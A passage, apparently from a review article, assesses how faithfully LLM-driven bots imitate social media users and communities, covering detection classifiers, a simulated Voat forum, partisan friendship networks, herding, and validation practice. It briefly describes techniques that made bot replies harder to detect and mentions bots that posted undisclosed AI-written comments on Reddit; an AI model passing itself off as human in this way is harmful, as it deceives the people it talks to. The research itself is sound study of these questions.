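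The bots used almost no positive words either (0.003 per post, against 3.10 for people), which is more puzzling because many of them were playing fans. By contrast, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, compared 1,000 real replies in each of two languages with replies by Qwen3 8B and found that the prompted model expressed positive emotion more often than people did. It also wrote more complicated sentences. They used software that judges the emotion of a whole reply, whereas Ng and Carley counted words, which may explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, the bots lacked the bad temper common in political arguments online.

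Fine-tuning on real replies can restore some of this, because the examples include insults, jokes and one-word answers. The fine-tuned Qwen3 was closer to the human replies on every measure. *CARD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the output repeatedly. It generates Reddit threads about credit cards from a plan that covers each comment's length, tone and stance, then rewrites comments until politeness, disagreement, repetition and other measures no longer differ significantly from those of real threads. But each plan draws on a real thread that began with the same post, so the match shows that the software can copy a pattern and gives little reason to trust the result for a post that nobody has answered yet.

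### Software that tells bots from people

Another test is to train a classifier to tell human texts from machine-written ones and measure how often it is right. If half the texts come from each source, a perfect imitation would keep the classifier's accuracy at 50%, the same as guessing. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. When the models had only a persona description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every site.

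The persona description had made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply. The researchers then added ten examples of the user's own replies, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. This agrees with Schwager and colleagues' finding that examples work better than descriptions. Adding relevant passages from the user's earlier posts lowered accuracy by another 2 to 10 points, and the best combinations brought it down to roughly 75–85%. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human usually lowered it by a further 5 to 10 points.

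Fine-tuning tended to make instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but often made the others easier to detect. Models without instruction tuning were the hardest to detect overall, so fine-tuning may work largely by undoing the effects of instruction tuning, which would give those models less room to improve. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. All of these models are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model writes more like an ordinary user.

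The most human-looking reply was seldom the one closest in meaning to what the user actually wrote. Pagan and colleagues picked both from the same 20 candidates. On X, picking the closest in meaning raised the median similarity to the real reply from 0.19 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same, while picking the most human-looking reply lowered it to 0.17. Simulations can't select replies by closeness in meaning, because that requires knowing the real reply in advance.

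A classifier's accuracy shows that two sets of texts differ, but the difference may not matter. Pagan and colleagues asked every model for a single sentence, while human users had no such limit, and word count was one of the stronger clues on Bluesky and Reddit. Replies of the wrong length might not matter much in a simulation of how news spreads. Toxicity was also a strong clue on all three sites, which is a more serious problem for studies of how arguments escalate, because bots that rarely insult each other give each other little to react to.

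### Readers who try to spot bots

People are much worse than software at telling bots from humans. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) had human volunteers and bots discuss politics on a private Mastodon server. The bots played ten personas and ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude. The volunteers knew that some accounts were bots but not how many. After each of three four-day rounds, they identified the accounts they thought were bots. They were wrong 58% of the time, according to a university news report (Wampler, 2024), which is worse than random guessing. This can happen if people assume most accounts are human when many are bots.

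The finding has held up in larger experiments. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to tell bots' posts from human ones in discussion threads. The participants also did poorly, but the researchers concluded that readers still felt some discomfort at the bots' posts.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 readers pairs of Reddit conversations under the same post, one real and one generated. The readers picked out the real one 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and only 56% against Llama 3 70B, even though the prompt just told the models to behave like Reddit users and assigned no personas. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge. People would probably do worse at spotting a single bot in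 a real feed, where they have no such pair to compare.

The best readers noticed much the same faults that the software detected. Of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time, about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. Others mentioned formal language, politeness, or too much agreement with other users. Several complained that the generated comments were too long, even though the models had instructions to match the length of the human ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that these comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

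Software detects bots better than readers do partly because a classifier trains on many replies from the very bot it has to detect, while readers see a few conversations and get no training. A bot can therefore fool most readers even if its writing differs consistently from people's. The readers' results are more relevant to a study of whether users would notice a disinformation campaign. But in a simulation where bots answer bots over thousands of turns, small, consistent differences could add up without any reader noticing them.

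Bot posts that pass as human may still fail to hold readers' interest. *@GrokSet* (2026) compared posts by Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, with human posts in the same conversations. Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. Users know that Grok is a chatbot and often want only an answer from it, so the figures may reflect its role as much as its writing.

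## How closely simulated communities match real ones

A simulated community can resemble a real one even if its bots are poor copies of individual users, because errors can cancel out. If half the bots post too often and half too rarely, the total number of posts may still be right. Conversely, bots that each write convincingly might spread their replies so evenly that the forum has no regulars. Researchers therefore also compare whole communities, looking at how many people post, who replies to whom and how hostile the discussions are.

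### Thirty runs of a technology forum

Many researchers run a simulation only once, which makes it hard to tell whether a match with the real community is due to chance. Tomašević and colleagues ran their simulation of Voat's technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum. They were testing operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its stated purpose, in this case reproducing the forum's overall patterns rather than particular users or posts. Voat's users leaned towards the alt-right, so the researchers gave every bot a right-of-centre persona. They used an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, because ordinary chat models tend to avoid conflict.

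In the table, two users are linked if one has replied to the other. The main network is the largest group of users who are all connected, directly or through other users, and its core is its most densely linked group. The figures are averages, except those for the top 1%, which are medians.

| Over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Users | 610 | 591 |
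| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Threads started by the top 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Core's share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Links with repeated interactions | 5.90% | 8.70% |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The simulated and real forums have similar averages for threads, users and daily activity, and their 99% confidence intervals overlap. This is limited evidence of a match because the real forum's activity varied widely from month to month, with a standard deviation of 146 threads, compared with 32 in the simulation. With that much variation, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 100 threads and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so it would probably have missed a simulation that was 10% too busy.

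### What the settings determined

Tomašević and colleagues set the simulation's size and pace using ten 30-day samples of the forum, which averaged 576 users, 618 posts and 665 comments. Each run started with 50 bots, and the software added and removed bots every day to imitate a forum where most visitors soon leave. The published daily rates are 30% for additions and 90% for removals, but the researchers measured about 60% and 75% on Voat. If the published rates applied to all the bots, the simulated forum would be empty within days, so the removal rate presumably applies to only some of them.

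Turnover has a large effect on the size of the community, whatever the exact rule. When the researchers raised it in a later check, daily active users rose by 40% and daily posts by 43%.

The settings also limit what the bots do. On each turn, the software draws two actions at random, and the LLM chooses one or neither. In this draw, reading has a weight of 40%, while commenting and sharing a link have 6% each. The researchers chose the posting and commenting weights to suit Voat, so the close match in the number of threads mainly shows that the calibration worked. Comments are harder to calibrate because one reply can prompt another, and the simulation produced 23% too many comments.

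The discussion topics also came largely from the inputs. The bots shared links from the real forum and had interests such as cybersecurity and electric vehicles, so it isn't surprising that 99.6% of simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat. The test was also lenient, because the researchers checked whether each of the roughly 24 topics in a run resembled one of 140 topics on Voat, not whether the simulation covered all 140. For example, one simulated topic about the news media was matched to a Voat topic whose typical words included "trump", "jews" and "goldman sachs".

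### Too few dominant users

In a forum of 600 people, the top 1% would be six users. Based on the shares in the table, those six would account for about 170 threads a month on Voat but only 30 in the simulation.

The researchers' settings made this gap almost inevitable. The bots' action budgets average about 1.5 actions per round and by themselves would give the top 1% of bots about 6% of all actions, far below Voat's 30%.

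Connections in the simulated reply network were also spread too evenly among users. The network's main part had 406 users, close to Voat's 414, but its core had about 80 members instead of 22, and the core's links to everyone else were less than half as dense. The best-connected 1% of users had 20.3% of all connections on Voat, compared with 7.2% in the simulation. Voat seems to have had a few people who exchanged replies with much of the community, while the simulation had many moderately popular bots.

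Another apparent mismatch may come from how the researchers counted users. They report that the main network included 66.5% of users in the simulation but 85.3% on Voat, the real platform. The Voat figure is based on only 486 of the 591 users, whereas the simulated figure is based on all users. Measured against all users, the shares are about 67% in the simulation and 70% on Voat.

### Hostile opening posts and milder replies

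Tomašević and colleagues measured hostility with a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. The overall averages were fairly close, at 0.143 for the simulation and 0.119 for Voat, but simulated opening posts scored almost four times as high as real ones, while simulated comments scored somewhat lower. Using the simulation to study how arguments start would therefore give misleading results.

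The researchers suspect that the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the choice of links made the bots too confrontational at the start of a thread. The format may matter too, because the LLM writes a commentary on each article a bot shares, whereas people often post little more than a headline, which leaves less room for insults.

Some of the hostility was also built into the personas, which specify how toxic each bot should be. The 5% of bots set to "moderately" toxic wrote more toxic messages than the others. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but they did not become more toxic further down a thread, so there was no sign that arguments escalated.

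### Whether missing memory explains the gaps

The bots' lack of memory may explain both the large, loose core and the shortage of repeated interactions. A bot with no memory of an argument is no more likely to reply to its old opponent than to a stranger. The bots do answer mentions, which keeps some exchanges going, but over a month this design would spread replies across many users.

The limit of three earlier contributions could have a similar effect within a thread, since an insult drops out of view after three more replies and can't provoke bots that reply later. The limit seems to affect how bots write. In exchanges between two bots, comments were worded most like the comment just before them. The similarity fell slightly for comments two and three places back and then stopped falling, as one would expect if bots pick up phrases from their prompts. However, the average thread had only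 two or three contributions, including the opening post, so most threads fit within the limit. The limit therefore probably explains little of the difference in how toxic the comments were.

Tomašević and colleagues did not test either explanation, as none of their ten variations of the simulation gave the bots a memory or a longer view of the thread. Neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, while removing only the political leanings had no clear effect. Giving more bots large action budgets almost doubled the number of comments and halved the core's share of the main network. Making comments much more common relative to posts cut the core's share by 59%. The oversized core may therefore have as much to do with action budgets and the mix of posts and comments as with missing memory.

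Even these results may not apply to the full simulation. The variations ran for only ten days, on a forum with about five active users a day. Before the researchers changed anything, the forum's messages had an average toxicity score of 0.459, three times the average in the main runs.

The technology forum was also fairly easy to simulate because it was small and its threads were short. Tomašević and colleagues expect the same design to do worse on a larger community, where lasting relationships and long discussions matter more.

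### How much of the network the LLM decides

In some simulations, the LLM does not determine who talks to whom. Jeon, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Conversations on Social Media with Generative Agent-Based Models*, use a conventional agent-based model to determine who replies to whom and what position each bot takes. The LLM then writes the messages. The results resembled human conversations on several measures of style, but the text differed in how predictable it was. If the pattern of replies in such a simulation looks realistic, that realism comes from the agent-based model's rules rather than the LLM.

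In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues start with real networks of about 1,000 very active users and let the LLM change the links. Two networks come from X discussions of COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and one comes from Bluesky discussions of the 2024 US election. At each of 2,000 steps, one user reads a few posts and writes a new one. With probability p, the user then drops one link and adds another, both chosen by the LLM, so the total number of links stays the same.

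The researchers compared the resulting networks with the real ones. On the vaccine network, they measured modularity, which is higher when a network divides more sharply into communities. The error was 0.026 for the best LLM and 0.064 for a conventional model that represents opinions as numbers. On Bluesky, however, changing links at random reproduced the average distance between users more accurately than any of the five LLMs did.

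Much of this similarity comes from the starting point. Gu and colleagues fitted p to each network and got 0.03 for Bluesky. At that rate, 2,000 steps change only about 60 links, so most of the real network remains at the end. The researchers compared the LLMs with random changes and with the conventional model, but not with an unchanged network, which would have shown how much the LLMs added.

Changes of opinion were much harder to reproduce. Most users never change their position, so a simulation can get 80–90% of positions right largely by leaving them unchanged. Among users who did change, the LLMs were right 34–46% of the time, depending on the model and the network, compared with 33% for random choices. When two LLMs faced the same decision, they chose the same link to drop and the same link to add only about 30% of the time. Yet their errors on the network measures were often similar,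 so a realistic network is weak evidence that the individual choices were realistic.

In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) had LLMs generate friendship networks among 50 Americans described by gender, age, race, religion and party. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people. When the LLM listed all the friendships at once, the network was unrealistic. It did better when it played one person at a time and chose that person's friends. When it could also see the friendships formed so far, the networks resembled eight real ones in density, clustering and the typical number of links between people, and a few people had many more friends than the rest.

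However, the LLM gave far too much weight to party. Chang and colleagues divided the number of cross-party links by the number expected if people ignored party. In a group of 25 Democrats and 25 Republicans with 200 friendships, about 102 would cross party lines by chance. An earlier study of Twitter found a ratio of 0.53, which would mean 54 cross-party friendships in this group. The LLM's ratio was 0.34 (35 friendships) when it was given the existing friendships and 0.18 (18 friendships) when it was not.

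These ratios are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose networks were most realistic overall. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines, and the network split in two. Adding interests to the personas didn't help, because the LLM generated partisan ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of the Democrats and almost none of the Republicans. A study of polarisation that used such a network would start with much of the division already present.

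### Following earlier votes

Yang and colleagues tested herding, the tendency to copy earlier votes, using 3,600 bots running on Llama 3 8B and almost 117,000 Reddit comments from 2023. The bots responded to an early like much as people did, but unlike people, they tended to follow an early dislike with more dislikes. The human results came from an experiment published in 2013 that used different comments, which may explain some of the difference.

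Yang and colleagues also showed bots false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. With 100 bots, an early like or dislike made no difference to how strongly the replies disagreed. With 10,000, an early dislike led to more disagreement, but an early like still had no effect. A small test population might therefore show no herding even if a larger one would.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a much larger test based on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs. Some of those people could see how often others had downloaded each song. In the new test, bots with personas saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one population that saw no recommendation counts and 16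 that saw each song's running count. In eight of those 16, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

The researchers measured herding with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations with counts visible, p, with its share without them, q:

D = Σ p · log(p/q)

The sum runs over all the songs, and D is zero if the counts make no difference. D grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations without counts. If counts shift the split to 60–40, D is about 0.02. If they shift it to 80–20, three times as far, D is about 0.19, almost ten times as much.

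On average, the divergence was about nine times the human figure when the songs appeared in random order and four times when the list was sorted by popularity, but models varied widely. With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally herded less than the others. Yang and colleagues used a small non-reasoning model, so their result may overstate the problem for newer models.

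People also recovered from a bad start better than the bots did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab populations that saw counts, later choices matched what people liked when they chose alone more closely than earlier choices did. The bots did not improve consistently in this way.

Hashemi and colleagues' results support the general finding that LLM-driven bots herd more than people, but they don't confirm its details. Yang and colleagues found excessive herding only after dislikes, but most bots in the music test followed the crowd too closely even though they could only recommend songs or leave them alone. The comparison with people is again imperfect, because the people listened to songs and could download them while the bots read lyrics, and nobody has yet repeated the new version with people.

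Herding also depends on how bots learn what others think. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of LLM social simulations, repeated a different herding experiment, in which a bot answers a question after reading how many others chose each answer. When the bot had to work out the others' views from a discussion instead, herding weakened and in some cases disappeared. Bots that follow a vote count closely may therefore be harder to sway in conversation. This doesn't undermine tests that use visible counts, because real platforms display likes.

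### The most and least reliable properties

Simulations are most reliable for totals and for the broad shape of a network. Researchers can calibrate totals directly, as Tomašević and colleagues did with the numbers of users and threads. Yang and colleagues' simulation of posts spreading on Twitter also roughly matched the number of people involved. Its average error across all measures of spread was around 30%.

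Unequal numbers of links appear under quite different designs. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeats an experiment in which each new bot chose its friends after seeing how many friends the others had. In the repeat, the researchers hid these numbers and had the bots talk to one another instead, and a few bots still gained far more friends than most. However, simulations reproduce the degree of inequality less reliably, as the missing dominant users in the Voat study show. They also have trouble reproducing how posts spread. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, chains of reposts were shorter than on Twitter.

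Simulations tend to understate variation. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) based their bots on conversations about the 2022 Italian election. The bots formed a realistic network, but their tone and toxicity varied less than in the real data. Chang and colleagues' networks differed less from one another than real friendship networks do. Tomašević and colleagues' simulated months were far more alike than real ones, partly because every run used the same settings while the real forum changed over the years.

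Simulated communities are least reliable at reproducing particular relationships and reactions: which users keep talking to each other, where hostility appears, how often friendships cross party lines, who changes their mind, and how strongly people follow earlier votes (herding). Better models may help with some of these, as they seem to with herding, but not all. In Chang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o separated the parties more completely than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

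## What a match with human data proves

The Voat simulation matched the real forum in the number of threads but did not reproduce the few users who start a large share of them. Whether that makes it a good model depends on its purpose. Moderators may need only the number of threads to estimate their workload, but a researcher studying what happens when a forum bans its most active users would learn little from the simulation.

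### Validity for a purpose

Tomašević and colleagues applied the standard of operational validity to their Voat simulation. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines this as the model's output being accurate enough for its purpose under all the conditions it is meant for. A model that serves several questions therefore needs a separate check for each, and one that is valid under many conditions may still be invalid under others. Sargent also recommends that modellers specify the required accuracy before they build the model, or very early on, so that they can't later lower the standard to fit whatever the model gets right.

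Conceptual model validation separately checks whether the theories and assumptions behind a model are correct. Suppose a model predicts that a forum will be as busy tomorrow as it was today. It may be accurate enough for planning server capacity, even though it doesn't explain why people post. But it would be useless for predicting the effect of a new feed, because the model doesn't include a feed.

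Researchers often build simulated networks to test changes that no real platform has made. They can compare the unchanged simulation with the real platform, but there are no human data for the changed version. To rely on its results, they have to assume that the bots respond to the change for roughly the same reasons people would.

### What 35 simulations checked

In their review of generative social simulations, Larooij and Törnberg followed references from earlier surveys and searched the Scopus database in March 2025. They kept 35 papers in which several LLM-driven agents interact and represent people. They sorted the papers' validation methods into five kinds, and some papers had more than one main method.

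| Kind of validation | What researchers do | Papers using it as a main method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Ask experts, crowd workers or an LLM how human the behaviour seems | 12 |
| Known patterns | Argue that the results resemble documented social behaviour | 14 |
| Human data | Compare the results with real posts, experiments or annotations | 12 |
| Similar models | Compare the results with those of earlier simulations | 1 |
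| Internal consistency | Check that the results are coherent and stable when settings change | 1 |

Fifteen papers relied entirely on subjective methods, mostly judges' assessments and informal comparisons with known patterns. Another seven used objective methods only as supporting evidence. Several used an LLM as the judge, so a model similar to the one that produced the behaviour assessed whether it was believable.

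The comparisons with human data often measured something irrelevant to the simulation's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulations built to test feed algorithms but validated by checking whether the bots' text resembles real posts. Unless the algorithm ranks posts by their wording, the relevant comparison is when users react and to whom.

Larooij and Törnberg excluded papers about completing tasks and papers that did not aim to resemble human behaviour. Their verdict therefore concerns only how faithfully simulations reproduce human behaviour, and is not evidence for or against studies of AI agents that write software together. The review's conclusion is the title of its journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026).

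### From human-looking output to a human mechanism

Researchers seldom spell out how a match with human data supports a prediction about people. The argument seems to be:

1. On some measure, the bots' output is close to human data, or judges cannot tell the two apart.
2. Bots that worked very differently from people would probably not come so close.
3. So the bots' behaviour arises in roughly the same way as people's.
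4. If so, a change to the platform will affect the bots roughly as it would affect people.
5. So researchers can use the bots to predict how people would respond to the change.

The first premise is true for some measures and false for others. The second premise is the main difficulty, because a close match can have other causes.

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, which modellers call equifinality. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, for example, the friendship networks came out alike whether the bots saw friend counts or held conversations. In both versions, the number of bots with k friends fell roughly as a power of k, and the exponents, −1.90 and −2.13, were not statistically significantly different. Earlier work had also produced very unequal networks when bots saw only names, probably because LLMs pick some names more often than others. A researcher who saw only the finished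 network could not tell whether popularity, conversation or a name had attracted the friends.

Modellers can reduce this problem by requiring a simulation to match several patterns at once, for both individuals and the whole group. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe this as standard practice for older agent-based models, but argue that it works less well with LLMs because researchers cannot read an LLM's decision rules. As a further test, they propose replacing each bot with a program that ignores the other bots and chooses at random, but makes each choice as often as the bot did. If the overall pattern stays the same, the bots' conversations probably do little to explain it.

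The LLM may also recall the episode it is supposed to simulate. One paper in Larooij and Törnberg's review had LLMs play countries in conflict, then compared their alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. An LLM trained on accounts of a war can get these right without reproducing how governments make decisions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing the names may not prevent this, because an LLM can often infer the episode from the remaining details.

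The best answer to this objection is to test LLMs on results they cannot have seen. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found only three studies that did so in the literature it reviewed. One of them, by Hewitt and colleagues, covered 70 experiments on samples representative of the US population. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the experiments' effects, adjusted for measurement error, was 91%, compared with 84% for laypeople's predictions. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain all of LLMs' success. But Hewitt and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a researcher would most want help with.

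### When the prompt suggests the result

A prompt can also lead the bots to the expected result. *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes six requirements for simulations of human behaviour and reports the percentage of 576 studies, from 350 papers, that met each one. The percentages leave out studies that gave too little information to tell.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
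| Profile | The bots differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | The bots respond to what other bots do, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | The bots carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompts don't push the bots towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most LLMs cannot work out the experiment from its prompts | 37.7% |
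| Realism | The researchers compare the results with human evidence, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six requirements. When the auditors gave six recent LLMs the studies' instructions, the LLMs identified the experiment and its expected outcome in 65.2% of cases.

The auditors also repeated some of the experiments with different prompts. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told the bots to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. An average of 56% of the bots believed the false story with that instruction, compared with 33% without it.

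Another experiment tested the theory that groups of three tend towards balanced relationships, in which, for example, the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The bots saw who was friends with whom and then updated their own relationships, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. The bots often cited the theory by name in their written reasoning. In the auditors' version, bots with varied profiles had to infer friendships from a discussion, under prompts that made the theory harder to recognise, and only 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced.

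These results show that prompts can create a finding, but not how often they do, because the auditors chose experiments that had already broken at least one of their rules. The auditors also relied on LLMs to judge whether prompts were steering the bots. These LLMs agreed only moderately with human judges and sometimes mistook an ordinary personality description for steering. Being able to name an experiment when asked may not change how an LLM behaves, although the bots' references to the theory suggest that it did for some.

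### AI-written posts in the human data

The human data may themselves contain text written by LLMs. The University of Zurich's bots, for example, left comments on Reddit that were not disclosed as AI-written. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that many crowd workers now use LLMs, so a "human" judgement of a bot may come from another LLM. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many AI-written posts are in the datasets that researchers use to test simulations.

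Simple arithmetic limits how much damage they can do to a comparison of averages. Suppose a share s of the supposedly human posts come from LLMs that write like the bots. Then:

measured difference = (1 − s) × true difference

If people averaged ten insults per 100 posts and the bots none, a supposedly human dataset that was one-fifth AI-written would average eight. The bots would seem slightly more human than they are, but they would still clearly fail to match the data. AI posts could more easily hide a small difference, and they could distort a network more if they attracted many replies. The objection is weakest for older data, such as the Music Lab results from 2006, and stronger for posts collected since chatbots became popular.

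### Four criticisms and a defence

Wu and colleagues' main criticism is that LLMs tend to act as an "average persona". Even when their typical behaviour is right, they vary less than people do. In one game, players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. Anthis and colleagues report that LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

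Missing variety can change what a crowd does, even when the average stays the same. Suppose 100 users will each join a protest once enough others have joined. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first user joins, which brings in the second, and eventually everyone takes part. If all 100 users instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would join first and the protest would never start.

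Some questions don't require so much variety. In Schelling's model, neighbourhoods can become segregated even if everyone has the same preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore still see a use for LLM simulations. They want researchers to report variation as well as averages and, where the bots vary too little, to limit their claims to broad patterns in the group. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed explicitly assessed variation.

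Taillandier and colleagues are concerned with what happens when flawed bots interact. An error may stay small, grow as bots pass it on, or disappear from view as all the bots drift towards the LLM's default opinion. They propose measuring this drift by comparing how much the bots' opinions vary at the start and at time t:

homogenization = 1 − variance(t) / variance(start)

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75. The simulation may then look reassuringly stable, because repeated runs reach the same consensus. People also influence one another, so the score alone doesn't show that the consensus is artificial. Researchers would need to compare it with the same measure for a human group. Taillandier and colleagues propose these tools but have not used them to measure how common the problem is.

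Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that realism itself can make a simulation less useful. They start from the Bass model, a standard account of how a new product spreads:

new adopters = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1% of the population adopts in the first year. Once half the population has the product, 4.25% of the population adopts in a year. A reader can see that adoption speeds up because there are more people with the product to influence the rest.

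Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with LLM characters such as Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. If each step represents a year, one conversation has to stand for a year of contact. Unprompted, the two may talk about the weather instead of gadgets. If the researcher tells them to adopt a gadget once enough of their friends have, the simulation follows the old rule again and the conversation is unnecessary. Without that instruction, it is hard to tell why any character adopted the gadget.

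The problem with time is smaller on a simulated social network, because one simulated post can stand for one real post. Zeng and colleagues think LLM characters suit studies in which language matters and conversations happen at a natural pace. However, they exclude studies that are mainly about how group patterns arise, and much of the work on simulated networks is of that kind.

The PIMMUR auditors add that better models may make the problem worse. In their pilot review, older LLMs recognised the experiments 50.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for newer ones in the full audit, though the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. As one remedy, the auditors suggest using LLMs trained only on historical texts, which would contain nothing about later experiments. But texts from before 1950 would also contain nothing about social media features such as reposts.

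Anthis and colleagues defend LLM simulations while accepting many of these criticisms. They describe lack of diversity, bias, excessive agreeableness, non-human mechanisms and poor performance in unfamiliar situations as tractable problems. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a wrong result does little harm because researchers will go on to test people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) takes this approach, using bots to compare possible changes to a platform before human testing, because browser extensions are expensive to develop and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

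This is a reasonable use, and most of the critics allow some version of it. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory simulations if the pattern survives repeated runs, rewording of the prompts and a change of LLM, and if human data could prove it wrong. But if the bots in a pilot ignore a change that people would have welcomed, researchers may never test it on people. The strongest evidence for the defence also comes from studies without interaction. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments measured how separate individuals respond to a message or question, and predicting those responses doesn't show that LLMs can predict what a network of people will do.

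### A simulated attempt to fix social media

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a simulation to test whether changes to a platform could make political discussion healthier. They based 500 bots on respondents to an American election survey and ran them on GPT-4o-mini. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked one bot, which could post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The bot's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't.

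Over five runs, the bots separated by party. The E–I index runs from −1, when all links stay within groups, to 1, when all links cross between them. It averaged −0.84, so about 8% of follows crossed group lines. Attention was also unequal. The top 10% of users had roughly 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, though in one run it was 0.01.

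Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes. The first four applied only to the half of the timeline that came from accounts the bot didn't follow.

| Change | Main results |
|---|---|
| Show the newest posts first | Followers and reposts spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
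| Favour posts that show empathy or reasoning | Partisan users lost much of their advantage and about 13% of follows crossed group lines, but attention became slightly more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the network, though bots followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, because reposts determine whom users discover and follow. They also say the problems arose without a recommendation algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with their set-up, since half of the original timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers. When the newest posts replaced them, the most-followed account averaged 56 followers instead of 203, so the feed seems to have caused much of the inequality in followers in this simulation. The separation by party is better evidence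 for their conclusion, because it remained after every change.

The patterns matched what researchers know about real platforms only in broad outline, which Larooij and Törnberg's own review classes as subjective validation. They aimed only for a broad match because they wanted a minimal model, not a precise copy. They also got the same general patterns with two other LLMs, which makes a quirk of GPT-4o-mini a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a bias that LLMs share. Chang and colleagues found that LLMs greatly exaggerate the role of political party in friendships, and bots with that bias would be likely to ignore the other side however often its posts appeared. However, Larooij and Törnberg cite research which found that exposure to opposing views is not enough to bring real people together either.

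The simulation therefore shows that bots like these, with a feed like this one, are enough to produce a divided and unequal network. It gives researchers a reason to doubt that showing people more posts from the other party will help much. It does not show that the six changes would fail on X or Facebook. Larooij and Törnberg call their versions of the changes upper bounds because these are more extreme than anything a company would adopt, but a platform could apply the first four to the whole timeline. Earlier research also suggests that people use a platform less when it shows the newest posts first, whereas the software kept activating the bots whatever their timelines contained.

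A better test would be to publish the simulation's predictions before a trial on real users. Anthis and colleagues recommend this, though they had not yet seen anyone do it. The prediction here would be that a newest-first feed spreads followers more evenly but leaves people following their own side. Researchers have already worked with platforms to test such feeds. But changing the feed for only a sample of users can't show how the whole network would regrow if everyone's feed changed, so this prediction would need a trial on an entire platform or a separate community.

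## What AI agents do on social networks of their own

Moltbook's agents post as themselves on a site modelled on Reddit, so researchers can compare them with people on a network of the same design. They have found both close matches and large differences. Either could come from the agents, the site's software or the agents' owners, and separating these causes is harder than measuring the patterns.

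### How Moltbook works

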